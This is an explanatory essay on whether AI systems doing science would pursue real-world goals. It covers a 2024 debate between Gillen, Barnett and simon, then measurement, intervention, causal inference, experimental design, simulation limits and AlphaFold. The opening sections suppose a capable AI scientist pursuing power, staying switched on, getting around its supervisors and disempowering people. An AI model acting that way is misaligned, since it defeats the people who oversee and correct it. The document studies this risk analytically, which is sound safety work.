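# Is scientific research a real-world task? Experiments, theory and the goals of AI systems that do science

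## The dispute and the terms it turns on

Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, disagree about whether scientific research is a real-world task. A task is real-world if its success depends on the state of the physical or social world and not only on the form of the output. Growing wheat is a real-world task, but solving a sudoku is not, because a correct grid stays correct whatever happens outside it. Some researchers argue that an AI that reliably brings about results in the world is dangerous if it aims at the wrong ones, while hardly anyone fears a chess program for that reason. AI companies want systems that can do research, so it matters whether an AI scientist would be more like that kind of AI or more like a chess program.

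The disagreement came out most directly in early 2024, in the comments on Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett's *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* (2024). The paper argued that an AI able to carry out large-scale novel science would probably pursue goals its makers did not intend, and that catastrophe would follow. A commenter, simon, agreed that an AI trying to achieve some future effect in the world is "generically" dangerous, meaning dangerous unless somebody takes precautions that are unlikely by default and may be very hard. But research seemed to simon more like chess. A chess program can choose strong moves without ever acting to prevent its own shutdown, and simon argued that a science system could in principle become just as reliable at producing insights without choosing any of them for their effects on the world.

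The example was a fusion rocket, a kind of spacecraft, not yet built, that would be propelled by nuclear fusion. In simon's view, an AI that can build one is generically dangerous, but an AI that can design one probably isn't, so long as the design rests on general principles and isn't tightly tuned to produce an exact effect in the world.

Barnett replied that science usually is a real-world task, and gave four reasons why a science-capable AI would be hard to confine to a safe domain. First, research requires measurements, experiments and repeated attempts, and he thought existing simulations were too poor for anyone to build a fusion rocket without these. Second, an AI trained in one narrow domain can still have objectives that reach outside it, much as people who discovered they lived in a simulation might start to care about keeping it running. Third, scientific value has no formal definition,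 so people have to judge the work by its use to them, which connects the training to the real world. Fourth, an AI trained in the usual way, on much of the internet, learns so much about the world that it could plausibly form goals about it.

Part of this persuaded simon, who conceded that a fully automated scientist would have to do real-world tasks and would therefore be dangerous. But simon still defended an assistant that "thinks up theory" and leaves the experiments to people. Rewarding an AI for its effects on the world, simon also agreed, is a reason for concern. However, simon accepted that knowing about the world would lead to having goals about it only in the case of an AI that rewrites itself. In such a system, even a slight tendency towards some real-world outcome would steer the rewriting to strengthen that tendency, and the system's other tendencies would not resist being replaced.

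Gillen then joined in and suggested that simon had two different machines in mind. One is a research assistant that looks at data and proposes theories, without considering experiments or how its theories will be used. The other is a planner that works only within a model of a hypothetical world, where a good rocket design is one that imaginary people could build and that would fly in an imaginary universe. For engineering problems, simon more or less accepted the second description, but warned that such a model can come dangerously close to reality, for example if it includes detailed political forecasts of who might block construction. Gillen agreed that a science AI without dangerous goals is possible in principle, but doubted that anyone would get one by default that was also capable enough to be worth having.

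### Goals, outcomes and training signals

A goal, in the behavioural sense these arguments rely on, is an outcome that a system keeps bringing about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, regardless of its internal workings. A rocket booster that corrects for wind and still comes down on its landing pad has the pad as a goal in this sense, which doesn't require it to have desires. A firework that climbs to a hundred metres doesn't have that height as a goal, because it won't reach it if someone tilts the tube. Having a goal is also a matter of degree. Gillen and Barnett give the example of a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but stays down after a hard shove.

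The definition needs to come with a range of situations, as a later forum dispute showed. The post *Chess bots do not have goals* argued that a chess program is not trying to win, since it does not react when an opponent makes an illegal move, bait weak players or seek out more games. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, answered that chess programs do pursue a goal and are safe because they can do so little. The two largely agree that the program steers towards a win among legal positions and towards nothing beyond them. Whether to call that a goal is partly a choice of words. For an AI system that does science, the important question is whether the range includes things like budgets, suppliers and off switches.

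Gillen and Barnett call a task *outcome-oriented* when people have to specify it by the result they want because nobody knows the steps in advance. Asking a cook for a cake is more outcome-oriented than handing them a recipe. Curing cancer is highly outcome-oriented because people can describe a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed, but nobody can write down the procedure for finding it. Designing the fusion rocket and building it are both outcome-oriented.

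An outcome-oriented task need not be a real-world task. Gillen and Barnett's examples of large scientific projects include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is a result in pure mathematics. Their argument in the report relies more on unforeseen obstacles than on laboratories, so Barnett's remark to simon about measurements and experiments is an additional reason, not their whole case.

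Behaviour is *consequentialist*, in the same authors' usage, when a system chooses its actions for the future states they lead to. (The word also names a family of ethical theories, which play no part in this.) Their formal version is a short causal chain in which actions affect a later state of the world, that state settles whether the system has succeeded, and the actions have no other route to success. With *A* for the actions, *S* for the later state and *G* for success, the condition amounts to

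P(*G* | *S*, *A*) = P(*G* | *S*).

A goal concerns an outcome if an observer who knows the later state can tell whether the goal was met without knowing what the system did. If the goal is a rocket in orbit, it makes no difference who sold the steel. Whether a buyer kept the rule "buy only from approved suppliers" depends on the purchase, regardless of whether the rocket reaches orbit. Gillen and Barnett call such rules constraints and point out that many tasks combine them with outcomes, as chess does with its legal moves and checkmate. They expect a capable system to do most of its problem-solving in pursuit of the outcome, because it has to work out how to handle unforeseen obstacles as they arise.

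An *instrumental goal* is something a system pursues because it helps with many other goals. Staying switched on helps with nearly any long project, and so do money, computing power and influence over people. The worry about mistaken goals therefore doesn't depend on guessing which mistaken goal a system would have. Once a system aims at the future, it will also have instrumental goals, and simon did not dispute this. But simon doubted the earlier step, in which a system comes to aim at the future at all.

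The remaining term is the *training signal*, the score or feedback developers use to adjust a system during training. They run the system, score its outputs, and change its internal parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is based on behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training. Gillen and Barnett imagine an AI trained to run a factory. Influence over the employees helps it run the factory, so training rewards gaining influence as well as managing well, and the system may come to value power over people partly for its own sake. That goal would become apparent only later, if the system had a chance to gain far more power than a factory manager has.

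These authors call a system *misaligned* if the goals and constraints that describe its behaviour differ from the ones its makers intended. Misalignment is mostly a nuisance in a weak system, but it is worrying in a competent one. In the report's version of the rocket example, whoever builds the rocket has to deal with a steel producer, test the steel, and renegotiate or switch suppliers if the tests go badly. A system that is good at getting around a bad supplier could use the same skill to get around its supervisors, if they stood between it and the outcome it pursued. The authors also assume that the system's goals would be at least as ambitious as the science it was built to do, which would put it in competition with people for resources and give it a reason to disempower them.

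They limit the claim to projects on the scale of curing cancer, leaving out fairly simple programming, which they think an AI can do both capably and safely. They argue that current training methods are unlikely to yield a safe AI scientist, not that one is impossible. They also write that some sections probably contain mistakes, which could plausibly change their conclusions dramatically.

### Four questions in one

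With these terms in hand, the exchange between simon and the two authors turns out to run four questions together.

1. Does the work touch the world? It does if the system measures or changes things, whether through its own machines or through people who follow its instructions.
2. Does the work need knowledge of the world? A rocket designer needs to know how steel behaves under heat. A chess program needs the rules and the board.
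3. Does the score depend on later events in the world? A fixed checking program gives the same design the same score whatever happens afterwards. A launch does not.
4. Does the system end up pursuing states of the world, that is, does it have goals in the behavioural sense over a range of situations that includes the world outside its subject?

Only the fourth bears directly on the danger Gillen and Barnett describe; the other three matter as possible causes or signs of it. The answers for the rocket depend on how the task is set.

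| Version of the task | Touches the world? | Needs knowledge of the world? | Score depends on later events? | Ends up pursuing states of the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot arm welds tank plates along a programmed path | Yes | Hardly any | There is no score | No |
| An AI solves given equations for the engine, and a program checks the solution | No | No | No | Perhaps not, Barnett allowed |
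| An AI designs the rocket, and a fixed simulator scores the design | No | Yes | No | Disputed |
| An AI designs the rocket, and engineers grade the drawings | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| An AI designs the rocket, and the score waits for the launch | Only through the builders | Yes | Yes | Both sides see the danger |
| An AI runs the whole project, from buying steel to launch | Yes | Yes | Most naturally | Both sides see the danger |

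Like many factory machines, the welding arm moves matter without pursuing a goal, so contact with the world does not by itself give a system goals. Barnett's point about experiments therefore needs a further premise, that research keeps running into obstacles nobody has programmed a way around.

In three of the rows the AI only designs, and its drawings might look the same in all three. The rows differ in how the developers scored earlier drawings during training. This weakens the contrast between building and designing as simon first put it, although simon added from the start that developers would have to avoid scoring that rewards effects on the world. Scores given by engineers are harder to classify. The engineers' verdict is itself an event in the world that comes after the output, and it reflects what they hope to do with the rocket, so Barnett counts such a score as being about the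 world. simon instead asks whether the criterion itself depends on what the design later causes.

"Design" also covers a wide range of difficulty. Another participant in the thread said that a language model of the time could already produce scientific-looking text, but that writing instructions from which a team of moderately competent engineers could launch a fusion rocket at the first attempt would be a very different task. The commenter thought an AI able to write those instructions would already have everything it needs to be generically dangerous. Gillen made a similar point in reply to simon, asking how a system could reject a design that fails because of a weakness in a metal no one has made yet, unless it considers what would happen once people built the design. In response, simon said that the system can consider this within a hypothetical world, and that when a problem does not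 depend on the output's real effects, ignoring those effects is the simpler solution and so the one that training will tend to find. Gillen, who like simon had no experiment to cite, disagreed that this was simpler and thought that a system's usefulness depends far more on how well it copes with new obstacles than on how little computation it needs.

Gillen has since restated his side with more emphasis on how a capable system chooses. In an informal post, *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, he recalls once believing that language models were useful without goals and that people could exploit this without risking misalignment. He still thinks this was roughly right about the models he had in mind, but now thinks he was wrong to extend it to useful superhuman systems. He argues that such systems must have some model of why certain actions lead to certain outcomes, and must choose the actions because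 of the outcomes, since they could not otherwise get past new obstacles. In a retrospective on the 2024 report, he adds that he now prefers to talk more about the true beliefs about reality that some tasks require and less about types of goal, though he considers the two ultimately equivalent. He is thus treating an answer to the second of the four questions as very nearly an answer to the fourth. Simon considered those questions separate, and in his view a design assistant could know a great deal about steel without pursuing anything that happens to it.

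## What experiments add to reasoning

A design assistant's information about how steel behaves under heat comes from people who heated samples and recorded what happened. How much more of this work new research needs, and how much an AI could do by reasoning instead, depends on what experiments contribute. Barnett gave measurements, experiments and repeated attempts as a single reason why science is hard to confine, but they serve different purposes, and some research needs only one of them.

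Philosophers of science long neglected these jobs. Hacking (1983), in the chapter "Experiment" of *Representing and Intervening*, complained that they constantly discussed theories but said almost nothing about experiment. He cited Francis Bacon, who taught around the start of the seventeenth century that people must manipulate nature as well as watch it, or "twist the lion's tail".

### Measurement

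Even observation takes more work than it seems to. *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward 1988) examines what an experimenter sees when measuring the melting point of lead, which textbooks give as 327 degrees Celsius. One standard method is to put powdered lead in a very thin tube, fix a temperature sensor to the outside, and note the reading when the tube changes colour. The readings differ slightly, partly because of the gap between the lead and the sensor and partly because observers can't tell exactly when the melting starts. If the errors are independent, similar in size, as likely to be too high as too low, and additive, then the average of many readings is a good estimate of the melting point, even if no single reading equals 327. The spread of the readings indicates how far off the estimate might be.

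Bogen and Woodward call the readings *data* and the melting point a *phenomenon*, something stable that quite different methods could also detect. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees, but no theory will explain why one reading came out a little low. Woodward (2011) later defended the distinction against critics in *Data and phenomena*. The distinction marks a limit for an AI that only reasons. With a good enough theory, the AI might calculate the melting point, but somebody has to melt some lead to find out whether the theory is good enough, and has to know the quirks of the equipment.

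These quirks can decide what anyone is able to discover. In 1973 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, detected weak neutral currents, a kind of interaction in which a neutrino strikes a particle in an atomic nucleus and remains a neutrino instead of turning into a charged particle. They thought that roughly 100 of about 290,000 photographs of particle tracks were evidence of this. Neutrons could produce similar events, so the physicists had to show that neutrons didn't account for all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which draws on the historian Peter Galison, the original design of one neutral-current experiment recorded only events that produced a muon, a charged particle that neutral currents don't produce. Its physicists changed the design after others impressed on them how much the search mattered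 to theory. If they had kept the original design, no later analysis of their records could have found neutral-current events.

In *The creation of phenomena* (1983), another chapter of the same book, Hacking argued that scientists often create the phenomena that their theories are about, instead of finding them in nature. Bogen and Woodward accepted this for some effects in particle accelerators but not in general. They pointed out that lead melts wherever it gets hot enough, and that usually only the data, not the phenomena, are confined to laboratories. On either view, scientists have to build equipment. To count neutrinos from the sun, for example, physicists buried a vat of cleaning fluid a mile under the Black Hills of South Dakota. From time to time they flushed out the radioactive argon that the neutrinos had produced and measured its radiation with Geiger counters. The physicists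 were only observing the sun, but this still took a great deal of engineering.

### Intervention

One benefit of changing the thing under study is that it gives people a reason to trust their instruments. Hacking asked why biologists believe what they see through a microscope, and part of his answer was that they interfere with the specimen. They stain a cell or inject fluid into it, and if it changes colour or shape as they expected, they can be more confident in both the microscope and what they saw.

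Intervention can also separate causes from effects. Suppose that half the people in a town are regular walkers (*X* = 1) and half are good sleepers (*Y* = 1), with 40 per cent doing both, 40 per cent doing neither, 10 per cent only walking and 10 per cent only sleeping well. Walking might improve sleep, giving walkers an 80 per cent chance of sleeping well and everybody else a 20 per cent chance. Or good sleep might give people the energy to walk, so that good sleepers have an 80 per cent chance of walking and everybody else a 20 per cent chance. Both accounts lead to the same four percentages. Surveying another million people would make the percentages more precise but would not help us choose between the accounts.

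Suppose an experimenter picks people at random and gets them to walk. If walking causes good sleep, 80 per cent will sleep well. If sleep causes walking, only 50 per cent will, the same as in the whole town, because making someone walk does nothing to their sleep. A hidden cause, such as an undemanding job, could also make people more likely both to walk and to sleep well. If half the town has such a job, and walking and good sleep each match having the job about 89 per cent of the time, the survey results would again be the same.

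| | Chance of *Y* = 1 among people who happen to have *X* = 1 | Chance of *Y* = 1 after someone sets *X* to 1 | Chance of *X* = 1 after someone sets *Y* to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* causes *Y* | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| *Y* causes *X* | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) explain why this works. An ideal intervention on a variable removes every other influence on it but leaves its own effects on other variables intact. The experimenter therefore learns about the variable's effects but loses information about its causes. So setting *X* can't distinguish the last two rows of the table, and someone who allows for hidden causes would also need to set *Y*.

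A single person who walks and then sleeps well is weak evidence, because this is fairly likely on any of the three accounts. But if 16 out of 20 people made to walk slept well, and the two directions of cause and effect had seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that walking was the cause would be about 47 to 1.

Observation alone is sometimes enough. Someone who only wants to guess which people sleep well can use walking as a clue, whichever causes the other, as long as nobody starts changing people's habits. Timing can also help show the direction of a cause, because a later event can't have caused an earlier one. With three or more variables, the pattern of associations can reveal a direction too. Rain and a sprinkler on a timer may be unrelated overall but related among the times when the lawn is wet, because a lawn that is wet without rain was probably sprinkled. If the wet lawn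 were a cause of both, or a link in a chain from one to the other, rain and sprinkler would be related overall. Eberhardt and colleagues call a variable like the wet lawn an *unshielded collider*, a common effect of two causes with no direct link between them. Inferring causes from data in this way requires assuming that no unmeasured variable affects several of the measured ones, that there are no feedback loops, that there is no bias in which cases enter the data, and that the independences in the data match the causal structure.

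When observation leaves the direction of some causal relations open, a small number of experiments may settle it. On the same assumptions, and if each experiment is large enough to show which variables are related, researchers who randomise one variable at a time need at most *N* − 1 experiments to work out all the causal relations among *N* variables. If they can randomise any number at once, they need only about log₂(*N*) + 1. For 1,000 variables, that means ten experiments instead of 999, though researchers have to control hundreds of variables independently in each of the ten.

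### Repeated attempts

The survey and the walking experiment both assumed that people report their sleep correctly. If the result had been odd, the experimenter might have doubted this assumption instead of the theory. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this problem famous in the early twentieth century. He pointed out in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that physicists never derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone, so when the prediction fails, they learn that at least one of their assumptions is wrong but not which one.

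Duhem's example was an experiment by Otto Wiener, who set out to refute Franz Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. The claim seemed to imply a pattern of light and dark bands, and the bands didn't appear. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's claim was compatible with the result if brightness depended on potential energy instead. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose an illness from symptoms in the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and inspect each piece.

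W. V. O. Quine, a twentieth-century American philosopher, extended the problem to every kind of knowledge claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, and it now often goes by both men's names. Astronomy shows how little logic helps with it. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, assumed an unknown planet was responsible, and found Neptune about where they had calculated it would be. When Mercury strayed as well, they looked for another unknown planet, this time near the sun, but there was none. Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit. Astronomers could not have known from the failed predictions alone that the two cases would turn out differently, so they needed further observations.

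Scientists narrow down which assumption is faulty through repeated attempts. They can test a new spectrometer (an instrument that splits light into its colours) on hydrogen, whose spectrum they already know, before trusting it with an unknown substance. They can also have other people redo the work. Einstein and Wander de Haas stopped looking for errors in a measurement of the electron's magnetic behaviour when they got the value their model predicted. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and eventually agreed on a value that did not fit the model. Each check relies on further assumptions, so these checks do not amount to proof. Still, a series of varied checks is likely to rule out some of the possible explanations, such as an instrument fault, a careless observer or a false theory.

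Some experiments apply a theory rather than test it. Duhem called these "experiments of application". Someone who measures a battery's voltage in order to light a bulb, for example, accepts the physics and only needs to know about that battery. Much of the testing in a rocket project would be like this, because the builders need to know whether their batch of steel is sound. An AI with a perfect theory of metals would still need somebody to test that batch, unless the design could tolerate any steel the supplier might send.

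### Choosing the next experiment

Experiments cost time and money, so it helps to know beforehand which one will teach the most. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a measure for cases in which the aim is to gain knowledge and not to reach a decision. It uses *entropy*, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If a set of hypotheses has probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

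H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The *expected information gain* of an experiment *d* is the entropy now minus the average entropy that will remain once the result *y* is in:

EIG(*d*) = H(*θ*) − E[H(*θ* | *y*, *d*)].

Here *θ* is what the experimenter wants to know, and E is the average over possible results, weighted by how likely the experimenter thinks each one is.

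Suppose that two hypotheses are equally likely and a test comes out positive with probability 0.9 if the first is true and 0.1 if the second is. After a positive result the first hypothesis has a probability of 0.9, and after a negative one it has a probability of 0.1. Either result reduces the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the test yields about 0.53 bits of information. If the probabilities of a positive result are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, about 0.97 bits of entropy remain and the test yields only 0.03. The experimenter would need about six more positive results than negative ones from this weaker test to be as confident as after one positive result from the stronger test.

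*Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, equivalently defines the measure as the *mutual information* between the unknown quantity and the result. It is zero when every hypothesis assigns the same probabilities to the possible results. In the walking example, if the only question is whether *X* causes *Y* or the reverse, each additional person surveyed yields exactly 0 bits. Making one person walk yields only about 0.07 bits, but the information adds up over repeated trials.

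The best next experiment usually depends on what the last one showed. Suppose a rocket engine fails on the test stand and the fault is equally likely to be in the fuel pump, the fuel valve, the coolant pump or the coolant valve. The uncertainty is 2 bits. Engineers can take a pressure reading that shows whether the fault is on the fuel side or the coolant side, or strip down one part to see whether it is broken. The reading yields 1 bit and stripping down a part yields about 0.81 on average, so they begin with the reading. If it points to the fuel side, stripping down the fuel pump now yields 1 bit and stripping down the coolant pump yields nothing. If it points to the coolant side, these values swap. Engineers who choose the second step after seeing the reading always identify the fault, but if they have to fix both steps in advance, they gain at most 1.5 of the 2 bits on average.

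At each step, the experimenter applies the formula using probabilities updated on all the results so far. *PASOA* (2024) calls choosing each experiment as if it were the last *greedy* or *myopic*. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) instead uses a neural network to choose experiments so that the whole series yields as much information as possible. However, Eberhardt and colleagues report that when experimenters can randomise only one variable at a time, no adaptive strategy improves on *N* − 1 experiments in the worst case.

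The formula also averages only over hypotheses that somebody has already thought of. Physicists once believed that light had to be either a stream of particles, which would travel faster in water than in air, or a wave in a material medium, which would travel more slowly in water. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water, which seemed to settle the matter in favor of the wave. But as Duhem noted, James Clerk Maxwell then showed that light could equally well be an electrical disturbance. Foucault's experiment was nearly ideal by Lindley's measure, even though the hypotheses it tested did not include this one. The formula in this simple form also leaves out what an experiment costs and whom it might hurt. An AI could rank possible experiments by their expected information gain and leave people to carry them out, but someone has to run an experiment before anyone gains information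 from it.

### Analysis without new experiments

Many AI systems already do research by analysing data that other people collected, without running physical experiments. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that success in programming has made such systems look more reliable than they are. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, can test each new version and discard those that fail, so each round leaves fewer candidates. An agent that analyses medical data can try a different statistical model or leave out a different group of patients, but neither change tests its conclusion on new patients. Fa and Culjak expect more rounds of analysis to increase the number of plausible stories, and conclude that "the verifier is not the analysis but nature" in much of empirical science.

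To illustrate the danger, they gave two agents the same American health survey from 2017–2018, and told Agent A to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed and Agent B to find no connection. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. Agent A reported that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood went with a score 0.045 points lower on a standard depression questionnaire, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.023 to 0.068 points lower, which excludes zero. Agent B reported practically no relationship, with a *p*-value of 0.855.

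The two results conflict less than this suggests. Agent B gave its figures per single nanomole, and after conversion its interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher. Agent A's estimate lies just inside that interval, so Agent B failed to find the association but did not rule it out. The demonstration is also only one pair of runs by agents told to reach a particular answer, so it does not show how often an agent with neutral instructions would mislead anyone. Fa and Culjak call it a toy experiment and claim only that such contradictory findings have become trivially easy to produce.

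The problem of the walkers gives their argument a firmer basis. Even if every analysis of the survey found the same association, it could arise because vitamin D lifts people's mood or because depressed people stay indoors and get less sun. Fa and Culjak cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the point that causal conclusions depend on assumptions about how the data came about, which nobody can test with the same correlations. They also cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's warning that no single experiment is enough to establish a natural phenomenon, however significant its result. They would therefore treat an agent's findings in empirical science as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. In the meantime, they want agents to spend as much effort trying to disprove a finding as producing it.

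Observation and analysis can also narrow down hypotheses, so the claim that only experiments can do this goes too far. Unshielded colliders can rule out causal structures without any intervention, and the discovery of Neptune required a new observation but no experiment on the solar system. Old data can also refute a new theory once someone compares the two. Lindley's measure leaves out this last possibility because it assumes a reasoner who has already worked out everything that follows from the existing evidence. No human or AI has done that, so both can still learn a great deal from analysis.

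Fa and Culjak expect that agents will eventually control the whole scientific process, including automated laboratories, and they consider this the only robust way to close the gap. This supports Barnett's claim that science needs experiments, but their argument doesn't rule out having people run them instead of the AI.

### How much contact different kinds of research need

Whether research is a real-world task depends on the kind of research, and the differences are mostly ones of degree.

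| Kind of research | What makes a result right | New measurements or interventions | Trying again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The rules of the formal system | None | Free apart from computing time |
| Analysis of existing observations | The part of the world the observations came from | None | Easy, but always on the same data |
| Computer experiments on programs | How the programs behave when someone runs them | Both, inside a computer | Usually quick and cheap |
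| Laboratory work | How materials, cells or particles behave | Both, in a small controlled space | Uses up samples, equipment and time |
| Field and clinical work | How people, ecosystems or whole machines behave in use | Measurements always, interventions often | Slow, and sometimes impossible |

Formal proof, like a sudoku, is not a real-world task. Duhem contrasted physics with geometry, where one of two contradictory theorems must be true, so refuting one proves the other. Physicists cannot prove a hypothesis by refuting its rival, because they can never be sure that they have thought of every alternative.

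Analyzing existing observations is a real-world task only in that its success depends on the world. A claim that vitamin D prevents depression is false if vitamin D doesn't prevent it, however careful the statistics. But the analyst doesn't have to do anything in the physical world, because others have already made the observations. Such analysis can still produce important work, as when Johannes Kepler derived his laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's observations.

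A computer experiment can study a program itself or use the program as a model of something else. A researcher who wants to know which of two sorting programs is faster can run both, and this is a real experiment on the programs, with measurement, intervention and repetition. If the program is a model of a rocket engine, running it shows how the model behaves, but whether the engine would behave the same way must be established separately. Fa and Culjak's contrast between software and biology depends on this difference. They write that for the coding agent, generating and running code is in effect the experiment.

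Laboratory work involves all the steps described so far, with physical things that can break, run out or behave unexpectedly. Field and clinical work also involves dealing with other people. In a randomised trial, which Fa and Culjak call the clearest gold standard for causal claims, someone has to recruit patients, obtain their consent and keep them from dropping out. These obstacles resemble the steel supplier in Gillen and Barnett's rocket project much more than anything in a proof.

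Large projects combine several of these kinds of work, and different people often do them. A theorist can contribute to an empirical science without running an experiment, which is the position simon wanted for an AI. For example, Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam's theory predicted neutral currents, but discovering them required experiments by other people with detectors.

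## How far existing data and simulation can replace experiments

Weinberg and Salam could predict neutral currents without running experiments because they could build on decades of other people's measurements. An AI trained on the scientific literature can draw on more measurements than any physicist could read. If it could use them, or simulations, to work out most of what is still unknown, it would rarely need new experiments. Barnett's first reason for thinking that science is hard to confine would then be much weaker.

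### How much a fast reasoner could infer

The boldest case for inference is a short story from 2008, *That Alien Message*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars start to brighten or dim, one every second. Each change gives astronomers one bit, and after seven weeks they have about four million bits, which form a grid. When a second grid arrives ten years later, they have two leading theories, and the new grid fits the theory that the grids show objects in a five-dimensional space. Eventually they work out much of the senders' physics, get onto their computer network, and trick one of the senders into mixing the contents of some vials, which form tiny machines. The people in the story stand for a fast AI and the slow senders for us.

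Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his evidence. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would "invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one. He bases this on a counting argument. One bit can at best halve the number of remaining hypotheses, so *n* bits can pick out one hypothesis from 2ⁿ. The basic laws of physics can be written in far fewer bits than a photograph, so in principle a photograph has more than enough bits to single them out.

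However, a bit halves the hypotheses only if half of them predicted something else. Yudkowsky accepted that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, argues that this is usually the case with apples. Two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds this would move each apple about a nanometre, far too little for a webcam to record. (titotal gives a tenth of a nanometre, apparently from dividing by the wrong mass, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder, and the apples may also change the airflow in a way that draws them together.

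The webcam shows both apples speeding up as they fall, but they would do the same in a spaceship accelerating at a constant rate, or if the ground simply pulled on everything. To explain the fall by masses attracting each other, the AI would have to suppose that an object out of view was some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. All these theories predict the same frames, so the expected information gain from more frames would be close to zero. Henry Cavendish could measure the attraction between two objects in the eighteenth century only because he had a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

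titotal also played a trick on the reader. The post includes a picture of an apple and another of some grass, and invites readers to think about how an AI could derive general relativity from them. Both turn out to be computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

A defender of Yudkowsky could say that he claimed only that the AI would think of general relativity, whereas titotal takes him to mean that the AI would have good reason to believe the theory. An AI that preferred theories with short statements over theories that are easy to compute might also rate Einstein's theory about as highly as Newton's. But an engineer needs more than a candidate theory, and titotal is right that the pictures could not confirm this one. This matters less for actual AI systems, which learn general relativity from textbooks, and titotal accepts that no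 real system would have as little data as the one with the webcam. A new project usually lacks more specific facts, such as the strength of an alloy nobody has made.

### Computing cost and noise

In principle, the alloy's strength could be calculated from known laws, but the amount of computing required makes this difficult. The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave, and the smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Even if a computer allowed each electron only ten possible positions in each direction, or 1,000 in all, storing a general state of all 28 electrons would take 1,000²⁸ numbers, or 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

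Physicists therefore use approximations, and the more accurate ones tend to take longer to run. A method whose running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and which takes a minute for 100 electrons, would take about 17 hours for 1,000. A more accurate method might take 100 minutes for 100 electrons and grow with the fourth power, so 1,000 electrons would take almost two years. A clever AI might find better approximations, and quantum computers may help with some of these problems. But nobody knows how accurate a fast approximation can be, and somebody usually has to compare a given one with a measurement to find out how accurate it is for a new kind of material.

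Heninger and Johnson (2023) describe a different sort of limit in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. In a *chaotic* system, such as the weather, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so no amount of intelligence can make up for an imperfect measurement for long. After about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the place and season. For pinball, a simpler example, Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of the disk after 12 bounces. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would let the player predict only about four more bounces.

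The post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts these limits but denies that they would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity. That seems right, since people cannot predict the ball either. Engineers also have ways to cope with chaos. Often they need only an average, and Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems can be predictable even when the details are not. At other times engineers can keep measuring and correcting, as the rocket booster does as it lands. But a machine that does this is in constant contact with the world, so reasoning has not replaced that contact.

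### What AlphaFold gets from old experiments

The best-known case of an AI replacing laboratory work is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and its function in a cell depends largely on how the chain folds. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Biologists usually have to get the protein to form crystals and scatter X-rays off them, or freeze it and image it with an electron microscope.

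AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without simulating how it folds. The 2021 version, AlphaFold 2, starts from the sequence of amino acids and looks up similar sequences from other organisms. If two places in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often needs a matching change on the other. A neural network uses these hints to estimate how the parts of the chain are arranged. It then produces a position for every atom and a confidence score for each part of the structure.

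DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters had been filling since 1971. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in a contest to predict structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. For half of its predictions, the error in the position of the protein's backbone was about a tenth of a nanometre or less, which is smaller than an atom. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for every structure in the training data.

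This is strong evidence that much of the information biologists wanted was already in the archive and the sequences. But AlphaFold 2 does less well on proteins with few known relatives. It usually predicts one shape even if the protein switches between several, and some stretches of protein have no fixed shape to predict. It also doesn't reliably predict how a single mutation affects a protein's stability, since the mutant and the original have nearly the same relatives. A later version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, but it was also trained on measured structures.

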